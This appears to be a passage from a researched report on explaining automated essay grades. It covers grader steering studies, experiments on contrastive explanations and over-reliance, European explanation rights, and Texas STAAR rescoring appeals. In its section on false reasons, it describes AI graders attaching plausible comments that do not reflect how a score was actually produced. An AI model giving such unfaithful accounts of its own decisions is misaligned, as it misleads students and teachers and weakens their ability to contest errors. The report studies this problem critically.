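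Even with such marks, it would be hard to tell. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, used 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English. Eighty trained people had marked the essays overall and then on ten criteria. The researchers kept the 12 most consistent markers and adjusted for how strict each one was. The resulting marks for complexity, logic and willingness to communicate all correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the overall mark. Good writers do tend to do well on most criteria, but marking the whole essay first probably also encouraged markers to let their overall impression influence the other marks (a halo effect).

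When marks are this closely linked, a grader can appear to assess a criterion without doing so. When Bannò and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for only an overall mark, that mark correlated more strongly with the human marks for complexity (0.93) than the mark it gave when asked about complexity (0.85). The gap was much larger for willingness to communicate, with correlations of 0.91 for the overall mark and 0.34 for the mark on that criterion.

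Another, less troubling explanation for the steering result is that the models were adding separate criteria into a total. The team measured only the overall score, not separate marks for grammar and vocabulary. The toy grader's formula has separate terms for length, claims and errors. Six extra errors lower its score by 0.3, and either correcting them or adding 60 words restores it. In the steering test, this grader could seem to have one shared control even though its criteria are completely separate. Removing what the directions have in common wouldn't reveal the separation, because the remaining change would raise one criterion and lower the others, and these effects roughly cancel out in the total.

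The results do count against a grader in which good vocabulary can't make up for bad grammar. The degraded essays came from high-scoring answers, so their vocabulary was already good, and steering with the vocabulary direction should have raised such a grader's scores very little. To distinguish the remaining explanations, someone would have to ask a model for grammar and vocabulary marks in separate requests, then check whether steering with the grammar direction changes the grammar mark more than the vocabulary mark.

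It is unclear how far these results apply to the graders that schools use. The median correlation between the models' scores and human scores was only 0.41, and none reached 0.8. Among the seven models that reached at least 0.6, the matching direction's advantage was only 1.9 percent, so weak marking alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the graders in use are usually fine-tuned or much larger, and the team tested neither kind. Researchers outside the company also can't steer a proprietary model, because steering requires access to its activations.

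### "You lost the mark on grammar, not vocabulary"

This sentence makes two claims. A teacher can test the first, that grammar kept the mark down, by correcting the grammar and regrading the essay. The steering result gives a reason to doubt the second, that vocabulary had nothing to do with it. In these models, steering with the direction for a different criterion raised a damaged essay's score almost as much as steering with the matching one. If a grader works this way, better vocabulary might also have earned the mark, whether the cause is merged criteria, a halo effect or a simple total.

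The evidence on this pair is weaker than the overall average suggests. The plausible range for the grammar direction's advantage over vocabulary runs from −0.018 to 0.112 points, which includes both no advantage and a meaningful one. Changing activations is also different from changing an essay, so the teacher would still need to have the grader mark a version with better vocabulary and the original grammar. If that version also gets the higher mark, the teacher should tell the student that either improvement would have been enough.

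A grader might use the same sentence to say that grammar was the student's weakest point, which is a claim about the essay rather than the mark. Bannò and colleagues tested how well markers identify such weaknesses. They converted the marks for each criterion to a common scale, averaged them for each essay, and looked for criteria with marks unusually far below that average. They measured success on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises false alarms more than missed weaknesses. Random guessing scores about 12.

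GPT-4.1 averaged 34, a single human marker 31, Llama 3.1 70B 31 and Qwen 2.5 72B 28. For grammatical accuracy and other kinds of correctness, GPT-4.1 got 25 and the human marker 26. Two human markers together did better on average than all three models. These are older models, and the reference marks may themselves reflect a halo effect, but a remark about a student's weakest criterion evidently deserves caution whether it comes from a person or a model.

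### Graders built from separate parts

Some providers avoid these problems by building graders whose parts people can check separately. According to a 2026 report on the Duolingo English Test, quoted by Huang and colleagues, scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". Duolingo confines each feature to its own part of the score, so it can calculate each part's contribution without probes.

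This controls how a feature enters the total but not what the feature measures. The language model that rates coherence learned from experts' ratings. If those experts gave lower coherence ratings to essays with bad grammar, the model may well have learned to do the same, and keeping the parts separate wouldn't prevent that.

The parts that candidates see are also much broader. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) explains that candidates receive subscores for reading, writing, listening and speaking, and that the overall score is the average of these, rounded up to a multiple of five. In its example, subscores of 90, 100, 110 and 120 give an overall score of 105. By that rule, five more points on any one of them would raise the average to 106.25 and the overall score to 110. Few contrastive explanations are this exact, but the writing subscore combines content, coherence, grammar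 and vocabulary, so candidates can't tell from the arithmetic what to change in an essay.

Even separately calculated subscores may add little information to the overall score. Duolingo tested this for its eight subscores, four of which average two skills, and only speaking and production (the average of speaking and writing) passed. The overall score was a better guide to a candidate's true writing level than the writing subscore was, partly because the overall score is so reliable. According to its manual, Duolingo reports all the subscores anyway because users want them and governments require them.

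Differences between subscores are even less reliable. The manual lists standard errors of 6.2 points for writing and 7.2 for reading. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 9.5 points. The candidate in the guide's example, who scored 120 for writing and 110 for reading, may therefore be no better at writing than at reading.

*Testing Academic Language Proficiency* (Cushing, 2025) compares the Duolingo test with TOEFL and argues that a commitment to automated question writing and scoring limits how fully a test can represent academic language. Its publisher, ETS, makes TOEFL, so the report isn't a neutral source. But TOEFL does ask candidates to combine information from several texts in their writing, and this skill is plausibly harder than grammar to divide into checkable features.

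Another option is to train a separate grader for each criterion. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) fine-tuned one set of models to score expression and another to score conventions, using about 12,700 school essays on each of three topics. To find which of 61 measurable text features were associated with the marks, they trained a simpler model, made of many decision trees, to predict each grader's marks from those features. These simpler models accounted for 81 to 95 percent of the variation in the graders' marks.

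Although the graders were separate, 75 to 90 percent of the 20 most important features were the same for expression and conventions. For expression, at least 90 percent of the importance fell on features that matched the rubric, compared with only 12 to 18 percent for conventions. The conventions graders may follow the rubric more closely than these figures suggest, because the features measured conventions crudely. The grammar check, for instance, covered only some errors of subject–verb agreement. Hemenway and Wolfe also stress that an imitation describes a grader's behaviour and not its internal computation, so two graders could share important features and still compute their marks quite differently.

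Several projects break grading into smaller parts. *Explainable Writing Scores via Fine-grained, LLM-Generated Features* (Bruno and Becker, 2025) builds the score from small features supplied by language models. *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues, 2025) scores the components of each criterion separately. The added detail helps a student only if it is right, and the paper reports just modest correlations between the automated and human scores for these components.

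*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) fits a model to the verdicts of LLM judges. The model scores each essay on several named features, and these scores add up exactly to the essay's total. The totals ranked essays much as people did, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.92 on essays by learners of English and 0.77 to 0.86 on American school essays. The four judges mostly agreed on which features mattered but not on how much each one mattered. On the school essays, control of the thesis separated strong essays from weak ones about equally for all four judges, while control of sentences did so more than twice as strongly for one judge as for another. The reason a student is given for a 3 could therefore depend on which judge was used. Anyone can check that the feature scores add up to the total, but they come from the fitted model,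 so they don't show how the LLM reached its verdicts.

A grader can also score an essay sentence by sentence, which would let a teacher point to the sentences that lowered the mark. Few collections of essays come with a mark for each sentence, so *Through the Sentence Lens* (Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach, 2026) estimates these marks from the scores of whole essays and trains sentence-level graders on the estimates. For language quality, most of these graders did about as well as one that scored whole essays. For content, the method worked better on topics with shorter answers, which makes sense because an argument often extends over several sentences. A grader that averaged separate sentence scores would give an essay the same mark whatever order its sentences were in, so it could not detect poor organisation.

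## What contrastive explanations do for students and teachers

A student who asks "why not a 4?" was probably expecting a 4. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues built explanations around such expectations in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025). Their program predicted which answer a person would choose, then explained why the AI's answer was better than that one. They wanted to know whether people who read these explanations would later make better decisions on their own.

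Participants picked the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, does little exercise, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggested pilates for her rather than resistance training, which many people would choose, because pilates does more for flexibility. The 628 American adults in the analysis did five of these tasks alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14.

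| Condition | Right answers during the 14 tasks | Wrong suggestions followed | Right answers alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who had seen the contrast with the predicted choice did better afterwards than people who had seen only reasons for the AI's choice. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (plausible range 0.11 to 0.60), or about 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. The predicted contrast's advantage over a random one was only marginally significant, so part of the benefit may come from comparing any two options. These figures are adjusted for how well people did on the first five tasks.

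Choosing an exercise for Natalie is more like marking an essay than writing one, because it means weighing goals, intensity and preferences much as a marker weighs rubric criteria. But exercises don't form a scale as grades do. The explanations also compared two exercises for Natalie as she was, without describing a change to her that would have made resistance training the better choice, so they were contrastive but not counterfactual. Students, moreover, have to produce a better essay, which is harder than recognising one.

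A grade arrives after the student has done the work, so the last row of the table is closest to a student's position. In that condition, the advantage over one-sided reasons was only 0.16 standard deviations and not significant. People in that condition also felt less competent and less free to decide than those who saw the contrast before choosing. All of these results are short-term, since the final test came straight after the 14 tasks.

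### Four outcomes that come apart

An explanation can satisfy people, make them trust the grader, help them predict its decisions or catch its mistakes, or improve their later work. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another.

In the exercise study, the contrast improved people's later decisions but didn't help them catch mistakes. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people in the AI conditions chose the right exercise 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people without AI on the same tasks. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the choice of foil contributed to this. In these cases the foil was an even worse exercise, so the comparison made the wrong suggestion look good. Similarly, if an essay deserves a 5, a true explanation of why it got a 3 rather than a 2 can make the 3 look fair.

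How competent people felt was a poor guide to how much they had learned (a correlation of 0.01). People who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, followed its mistakes slightly more often (a correlation of 0.22). They were also more accurate overall (0.26), presumably because the AI was usually right.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) separated satisfaction from understanding more directly. They asked 189 people to choose the best age to start claiming an American state pension in invented cases. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. A third got no explanation, a third got explanations that contained no new information, and a third got accurate explanations of the calculation behind the answer. Then they all did ten more cases without help.

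People who read the informative explanations made smaller errors than those who read the empty ones, and the type of explanation accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in errors. The empty explanations were no better than none. Yet people rated the two kinds as equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

Students can also learn from feedback that many of them don't much like. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which a language model marked mathematical proofs and students received feedback on the part of the rubric they had missed. Their proofs scored 11 percent better than those of students without the grader, but only about half said they were satisfied with it and that it had helped. The comparison doesn't separate the effect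 of the feedback from the effect of getting immediate marks.

### Teachers who see the grader's reasons while marking

Li, Shan, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on educators as they marked. According to Claire Labs' summary, *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices*, educators who saw an AI's reasons in ordinary prose wrote better feedback than those who had no AI help or saw only highlighted "important words". They were also much more satisfied, but their grading accuracy did not improve significantly. Educators who had seen the AI's insights assessed work more effectively in later tasks, even without AI. The summary gives no sample size or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much these results would matter in a school.

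*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes in a task close to grading. Its 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor's reply praised a student effectively. Each person judged 20 replies without AI, 20 with GPT-4's verdict alone, 20 with the verdict and written reasons, 20 with the verdict and highlighted phrases, and 20 with all three. GPT-4 was wrong about four in every 20 replies.

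When the AI was wrong, people made the same mistake about 72 percent of the time without written reasons and 78 percent with them (averaged over the groups with and without highlights). Without any AI, they got about 53 percent of such replies wrong, so many of these replies were difficult anyway. After allowing for stable differences between people, the written reasons accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in how often people repeated the AI's mistakes. Highlighting had no significant effect on this rate.

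Written reasons also made people less likely to reject the AI's correct verdicts. Overall, the reasons did not significantly affect accuracy, and people who saw them took ten to twelve seconds over each reply instead of six or seven. The trained tutors followed fewer wrong verdicts than the other participants, but they also overruled more of the correct ones. Accepting every verdict would have given 80 percent accuracy, more than either group achieved in any condition.

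Following the AI was therefore often the better policy on average. But teachers usually check a grader to find its mistakes, and written reasons made people worse at finding them. The judgements were short yes-or-no decisions, though, and a teacher who reads a whole essay may resist a bad reason more easily.

Teachers may not often try to correct AI output. Borchers et al. (2026) studied 117 teachers and 1,349 items of AI-written feedback, and found that the teachers passed on about 80 percent without editing it. Much of that feedback may have been good, so this does not prove over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when they had a favourable attitude to AI, or when correcting them took extra effort. A marking program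 that accepts the AI's grade with one click but requires a written comment to change it would create the same problem.

The wording of reasons matters to teachers too. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance* found that teachers understood explanations based on the subject they teach more easily than explanations based on data, and that understanding correlated with trust. An explanation such as "No evidence for the second claim" will therefore probably win more trust than a statistic about sentence structure, even if only the statistic is faithful to the model's reasoning.

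### Students who learn how the grader works

Studies of students have mostly measured trust, and their results conflict. *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation* (Conijn, Kahr and Snijders, 2023) compared giving students no explanation with giving them either a written account of how the essay grader worked in general or a statement of its accuracy. Neither explanation affected students' trust or motivation, but the gap between the grade a student expected and the grade the system gave had a large influence.

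This result is weak evidence against contrastive explanations, because neither of the two explanations was contrastive. It may even support them. The natural foil is the grade the student expected, and a general description of the grader doesn't tell a student who expected a 4 why the essay got a 3. A provider could ask students to estimate their grade before revealing it, then explain the difference. It is uncertain whether this would help, since people in the exercise study disliked having the AI criticise a choice they had already made.

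*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* found that explaining how SHAP divides up a score significantly increased trust in an essay grader. Orgill and colleagues got a mixed result in an introductory programming course, where students explained in plain English what pieces of code did and GPT-4 marked their answers. Before starting, 81 students read that the grader was about as accurate as human graders, judged overall meaning and was occasionally wrong. They also saw its past accuracy on each question. Another 74 students learned only that an AI was marking their answers.

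On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on average and the others at 0.59, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. Both groups had the same grader. The information didn't make students more willing to have the grader mark a real test. The two groups' test scores didn't differ significantly, though the activity was too short to expect much learning. The study also didn't check whether the informed students were better at recognising a wrong mark, so their higher rating may simply reflect what they had been told.

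Orgill and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Li's team deliberately introduced grading errors. Accepting wrong answers harmed students' learning, because students were less likely to suspect a mistake when they were marked right. Rejecting correct answers harmed only some students, probably the less engaged ones. Contrastive explanations given on request would tend not to reveal the more harmful kind of error, since few students with an undeserved 4 will ask why they didn't get a 3.

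### Whether people prefer a contrast

People often ask why one thing happened rather than another, but they don't always prefer explanations in that form. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) presented participants with three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations of what the machine did, one read contrastive explanations and one read none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions. The 104 people in the analysis showed a significant preference for the contrastive version in two of the six situations and for the full version in two others.

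A poor choice of foil may explain one of the failures. The contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot had turned the pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it. A participant who had never thought of tossing it might have wanted to know why the robot was turning it at all, but the explanation left out that the pancake was ready.

In Winikoff's study, contrastive explanations produced about half a point more trust than full ones on a five-point scale, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read none. Participants rated their own understanding higher with the contrastive version in only one situation, and Winikoff didn't test whether they could predict what the machine would do next.

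Studies that do test understanding have mixed results on whether it goes with satisfaction. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reviews one experiment in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but didn't significantly improve people's predictions of the system compared with simpler explanations. In another, by Wang and Yin, counterfactuals improved predictions without reliably increasing people's confidence. Preference is therefore not a dependable sign of understanding, and people may not notice when the two differ. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding of a system lower after being tested on it. A teacher could use the same check by asking a student to predict another essay's grade before asking whether the explanation was clear.

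### When a convincing reason is false

Talsania and colleagues point out that students and teachers tend to assume that an explanation reflects how the grader reached the score. Suppose the toy grader gives the 300-word essay a 3, and a language model adds the comment "You need a clearer argument." The toy grader's formula doesn't include clarity, but the comment sounds reasonable, so the student may like it and trust the grader more. A teacher who believes the comment will expect the grader to penalise rambling. If another student then gets a 4 for a 500-word essay that mostly repeats itself, the teacher has less reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

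A student who is wrongly told that the argument lowered the grade may work on it and write a better essay, whether or not the grade rises. A student who is correctly told that the essay lacked certain words can predict this grader better but may write worse. A false explanation can therefore improve a student's writing while leaving both student and teacher mistaken about how the grader works.

The experiments support parts of this account. The pension study shows that an explanation can satisfy people without informing them, and Shymanski and colleagues cite work by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations increased trust as much as real ones did. Chen and colleagues show that written reasons can lead people to accept more of an AI's mistakes, though they didn't test whether GPT-4's reasons were faithful. Orgill and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Hsu and colleagues in which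 some students wrongly believed that their grader only looked for keywords, and such false beliefs often led to poor answering strategies.

Some of the reasons given in the exercise study were also unfaithful. To make the AI err, Buçinca and colleagues took its suggestion from their model of ordinary people's choices, but they based the contrast on an expert's priorities. The reasons had therefore not produced the suggestion, and people still followed it more than half the time. The study had no wrong suggestions with faithful reasons for comparison, so it can't show that unfaithfulness made people more likely to follow the wrong ones. Unfaithful explanations probably make it harder for people to catch errors, but this is unproven because none of these experiments compared faithful and unfaithful explanations that were equally convincing.

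There also seems to be no published experiment in which students received counterfactual versions of their own work and then revised it. McNichols and colleagues produced suitable rewrites but didn't test them on students. A useful trial would give some students an edit that improves the essay and raises its grade, others an equally sensible edit that leaves the grade unchanged, and a third group ordinary comments based on the rubric. Everyone would revise the essay and later write a new one on another topic. People who didn't know which feedback each student had received would have to mark both essays, because the automated grader might give higher marks to students who had merely learned its weaknesses. The students would also predict the automated grader's marks for a few unfamiliar essays, including some it had marked wrongly.

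## What a contested grade needs

A student who disputes a grade has to convince someone who can change it, such as an exam board, an ombudsman or a judge. That takes evidence, and the school or the company that runs the grader has most of it. The law determines what the student can demand to see.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the main ruling on what this phrase requires.

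The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy. The assessment company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the score and the refusal conflicted, the assessment company had to explain why.

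The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A comment that a language model writes afterwards to fit a grade would not meet this requirement, however sensible it sounds. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse anyone from explaining it, but a company can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, because the Court considered neither concise and intelligible enough.

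Paragraph 62 of the judgment comes closest to contrastive explanation. In a case like this one, the Court of Justice of the European Union wrote, a national court "could, inter alia, find" that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result is clear enough. A national court may therefore accept a counterfactual, but the judgment doesn't oblige any company to provide one, and the formal ruling at the end omits the point. In its press release, the Court wrote only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

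A counterfactual may also fail to serve the right's purpose, which the Court described as letting people give their view of a decision and contest it. Suppose the toy grader's provider tells a student only that 100 more words would have earned a 4. This explanation doesn't reveal the student's best ground for an appeal, which is that the grader gives padding the same credit as argument. The provider could also have chosen a counterfactual that didn't mention length.

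The assessment company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the disputed material to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to material that contains other people's personal data. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this rule incompatible with the GDPR.

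All of this concerned credit, and applying it to a grade takes several more steps. The first is easy, because in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) the Court held that a candidate's written answers in a professional exam and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had asked to see his script after failing an exam. The ruling lets candidates correct the record if someone mixed up the scripts or lost some pages, or if the comments don't accurately record the examiner's assessment. It doesn't let them correct wrong answers afterwards or entitle them to the exam questions. An automated comment that gives a false reason for the grade might count as an inaccurate record of the assessment, though the Court had human examiners in mind.

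The next step is to show that the decision was solely automated. A decision is not solely automated if a teacher reads the essay and decides the mark, but it probably still is if the teacher merely approves the automated grader's mark. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right where a lender draws strongly on it. The grade must also affect the student significantly, which is plausible for a school-leaving exam but not for a practice essay.

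Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply even when a teacher approves the grade, because it covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. The Act lists evaluating what students have learned as a high-risk use. People can ask the school or other user of the system for an explanation if such a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A school could provide all that without naming any change that would have raised the grade. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

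The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. The EU has since moved to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may stay the same. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter, so a provider could argue that the right under Article 86 doesn't cover any of these systems until then. A student who wants to rely on that right before December 2027 should expect a dispute about when it starts.

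### Academic judgement in Britain

In England and Wales, students can take complaints about a university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from considering matters of academic judgement. The courts also decline to decide what mark a piece of work deserves. A student can complain about a factual mistake or an unfair procedure, but not simply that the work deserved a higher mark.

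Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI marking weakens this protection. The OIA defines academic judgement as judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. The rule therefore assumes that an expert looked at the work and formed a view. The OIA can investigate whether anyone did, because that is a question of fact.

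Universities usually reply that an academic checks the AI's mark and signs it off. Dickinson doubts that this is much of a safeguard, and cites a working paper on AI marking by Ofqual, England's exams regulator. The paper warns that people who check a mark may anchor on it, and that AI marking is no more efficient if they properly review every answer. So it is more efficient only when the academic doesn't fully rethink the mark, and then the mark is no longer the academic's own judgement.

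The argument is persuasive but unproven. In the one relevant complaint Dickinson describes, an MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than the result of a detection tool. A university that openly used an automated grader could also say that its academics wrote the rubric, chose the system and checked a sample of its marks. That is expert judgement of a kind, though it would be a weak answer to a student whose essay no academic had read.

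Contrastive evidence might help such a student get a hearing, because it supports a claim about how the university produced the mark rather than a claim about academic judgement, such as "My essay deserved a 68". If the student says that the mark goes up by five when they paste the question in at the end, the OIA could check this without judging the essay.

### What the Texas appeals show

American students have none of these European rights, but anyone who disputes a mark on Texas's annual school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), can ask for a person to mark the answer again. An automated scoring engine marks most of the written answers, and people mark the rest.

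Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that requests to rescore the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 scores went up in 2026, twice as many as the year before. Computers had first graded 58 percent of these answers, and people had graded the rest.

Computers had given 58 percent of the scores that were later raised. That doesn't establish that they make more mistakes, because calculating their error rate would also require knowing how many of the disputed answers they had graded. The table shows what the 2026 figures would mean under three assumptions, if every raised score came from one of the 64,489 requests.

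| Share of disputed answers first graded by computer | Computer-graded answers that went up | Human-graded answers that went up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The last row uses the approximate share of all written answers that the engine scored in spring 2024, as reported in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. If the engine scored the same share of the disputed answers in 2026, reviewers raised human marks nearly twice as often as the engine's.

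Even that would not show that people mark worse, because they get the harder answers. In spring 2024, people marked about 2.7 million of 9.7 million answers. Roughly a third of those 2.7 million were a random sample, and the system sent people the rest because the engine's score had low confidence or the answer looked unusual.

The success rate of the requests, about 21 percent in 2026, isn't an error rate either. Districts choose which answers to submit, and the agency told one superintendent in 2025 that they usually pick ones with a reasonable chance of success. The News-Journal reports that the agency also didn't let a review lower a score that year. If two careful markers each miss the true mark by about a point, at random in either direction, the higher of their two marks will be a little over half a point too high on average, so some scores would go up on review even if the first marker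 had no bias.

The agency's preferred figure has the opposite weakness. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed for fewer than 0.5 percent of the open-ended reading answers. But more than 3.2 million students took the tests, and there was only about one rescoring request for every 50 of them, so nobody knows how many of the unreviewed scores would have changed.

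Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) also reports that nearly 90 percent of the 250-odd districts and charter networks that submitted requests had at least one score raised. But a district that submitted ten answers, each with a one-in-five chance of a higher score, would have an 89 percent chance of getting at least one score raised.

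The random sample is a much better source. About a tenth of all answers, chosen at random, go to human markers who don't see the engine's score. In 2024 the engine met the agency's standards on every question in this sample. For essays, this meant a QWK of at least 0.7 with the final human scores and an average score within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. The agency left out of this test any answers that the engine or the human markers had flagged as too short, copied or otherwise unusual. Many individual marks could also be wrong even when the average is good.

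Districts have tried to use surprising test results as evidence in court. Five of them, later joined by 28 others, sued to stop the state from publishing school ratings based partly on the 2024 tests. They lost in the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). One witness for the districts couldn't explain a drop of eight percentage points in fifth-grade science scores. A state official pointed out that these pupils had been in first grade when schools closed in spring 2020. The court held that only expert testimony could show that automated scoring was unreliable, and the districts had offered none. An expert could have told the court much more by altering several hundred answers and having the engine mark both versions, though the state would have had to allow access to it.

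### Matching the evidence to the complaint

What a student needs to prove depends on what went wrong. A contrastive explanation is more useful for some complaints than for others.

| Complaint | What a contrastive explanation adds | What else the student needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Whether the grade changes once someone corrects the suspected fault | Logs, the text that the grader received, the model version |
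| Misapplied rubric | Whether the grade responds to the criterion in question | The scoring rules, and a human mark based on the same rubric |
| Bias | A suspicion worth testing | The same test on many candidates, with neutral edits for comparison |
| Unequal treatment of similar work | Which difference between the two pieces affected the grade | Both pieces, a record of how each got its mark, fresh marks for both |
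| Disputed judgement | How close the work was to the next grade | Fresh marks from people who haven't seen the first one |

**Technical fault.** Dallas's 2025 results show why logs matter. The district submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85 percent came back with higher scores. In nearly 40 percent of cases, the gain was at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. The superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, asked, "What happened in third grade?"

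Automatic zeros are one possible cause of the Dallas gains, though nobody has shown that they were. Under the 2024 rules, an essay got a 0 without human review if it had eight words or fewer, or if at least 80 percent of its text was copied from the passage or the question. These two rules applied to about 15 percent of third-grade essays that year. The contrastive explanation for an eight-word essay is exact, because a ninth word would have removed the automatic zero, though the engine might still have given a 0. The logs should record which essays received an automatic zero, and checking them would be quicker and more certain than rewording the essays.

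The student also needs to know which version of the grader produced the mark. Partway through the spring 2024 season, the state's contractor retrained the engine on that season's answers and then rescored all of them. An explanation from the earlier version could faithfully explain a score that no longer counted. According to The Austin Chronicle, the agency also pauses and reprograms an engine that doesn't match human scoring well enough. With a commercial language model, the provider may withdraw the old version, and then nobody can rerun the grade. A school that uses such a model for important marks should settle appeals while the version is still available.

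Individual appeals are the wrong way to find faults that affect large numbers of students. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit after the state manually rescored some answers in an annual review. Rescoring on request raised about half that many scores that year. The Texas Tribune reports that the automated engine had graded none of the answers rescored in the review.

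**Misapplied rubric.** Texas essays receive one mark for ideas and another for conventions such as spelling and grammar. Under the rubric, a 0 for ideas also means a 0 for conventions. A student who spelled everything correctly and got a 0 for conventions might reasonably ask why. Correcting the punctuation won't change the mark, and a comment that blames the grammar would be false, so the student should challenge the mark for ideas.

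This rule could also explain some of the large gains in third grade. The final mark on each criterion is the sum of two markers' scores, or double an expert's score. If an essay first gets 0 for ideas and an expert then gives it 1 for ideas and 1 for conventions, it gains 4 points out of 10. The two results differ by only one step on the ideas scale, so an ordinary disagreement can look like a serious fault. If the 2025 scoring worked this way, the separate marks for ideas and conventions would show how often this happened.

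**Bias.** Proving bias against second-language phrasing takes tests on many essays, with neutral paraphrases for comparison. A higher grade after changing a few phrases in one essay is not enough. An exam board can arrange these tests far more easily than a student can. Boards should not rely only on comparing the grader's marks with human marks for each group of students, one of the checks in the Texas report, because the two sets of marks will agree if the human markers share the bias.

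**Unequal treatment.** Two students with nearly the same answer can get different marks because different markers saw them. This can happen by design in Texas, which sends a random tenth of answers to people. That isn't unfair in itself, but the record should show how each answer got its mark. The same people should then mark both answers without knowing which got which score. If they give both the same mark, the differing passages can be moved from one answer to the other and the grader rerun to see what caused the gap. The other student's answer is that student's personal data, so in Europe the student contesting the grade may have no right to see it. The solution in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would work here, with a court or data protection authority looking at both answers and deciding what to disclose.

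**Disputed judgement.** Most students who appeal probably just think their work deserved a higher mark. Contrastive explanations help least with this complaint. Even if a faithful explanation shows that one more piece of evidence would have raised the grade, the essay may deserve the higher grade without it.

A fresh human mark is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Scott Brister, the judge who wrote the Texas opinion, observed that a review shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". Averaging several independent marks reduces the error. If each marker is typically off by one point, the average of two marks is typically off by 0.7 and the average of four by 0.5. Only the marks count, because the markers' reasons may be no more faithful than the grader's.

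The new markers should not see the original grade or its explanation until they have finished. Dickinson describes a 2026 experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Some were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. When the mark was too low, the teachers who thought it came from an AI corrected it less and ended up 22 percent further from the correct mark. When it was too high, the stated source made no difference. This matters for appeals because students mostly contest marks that seem too low.

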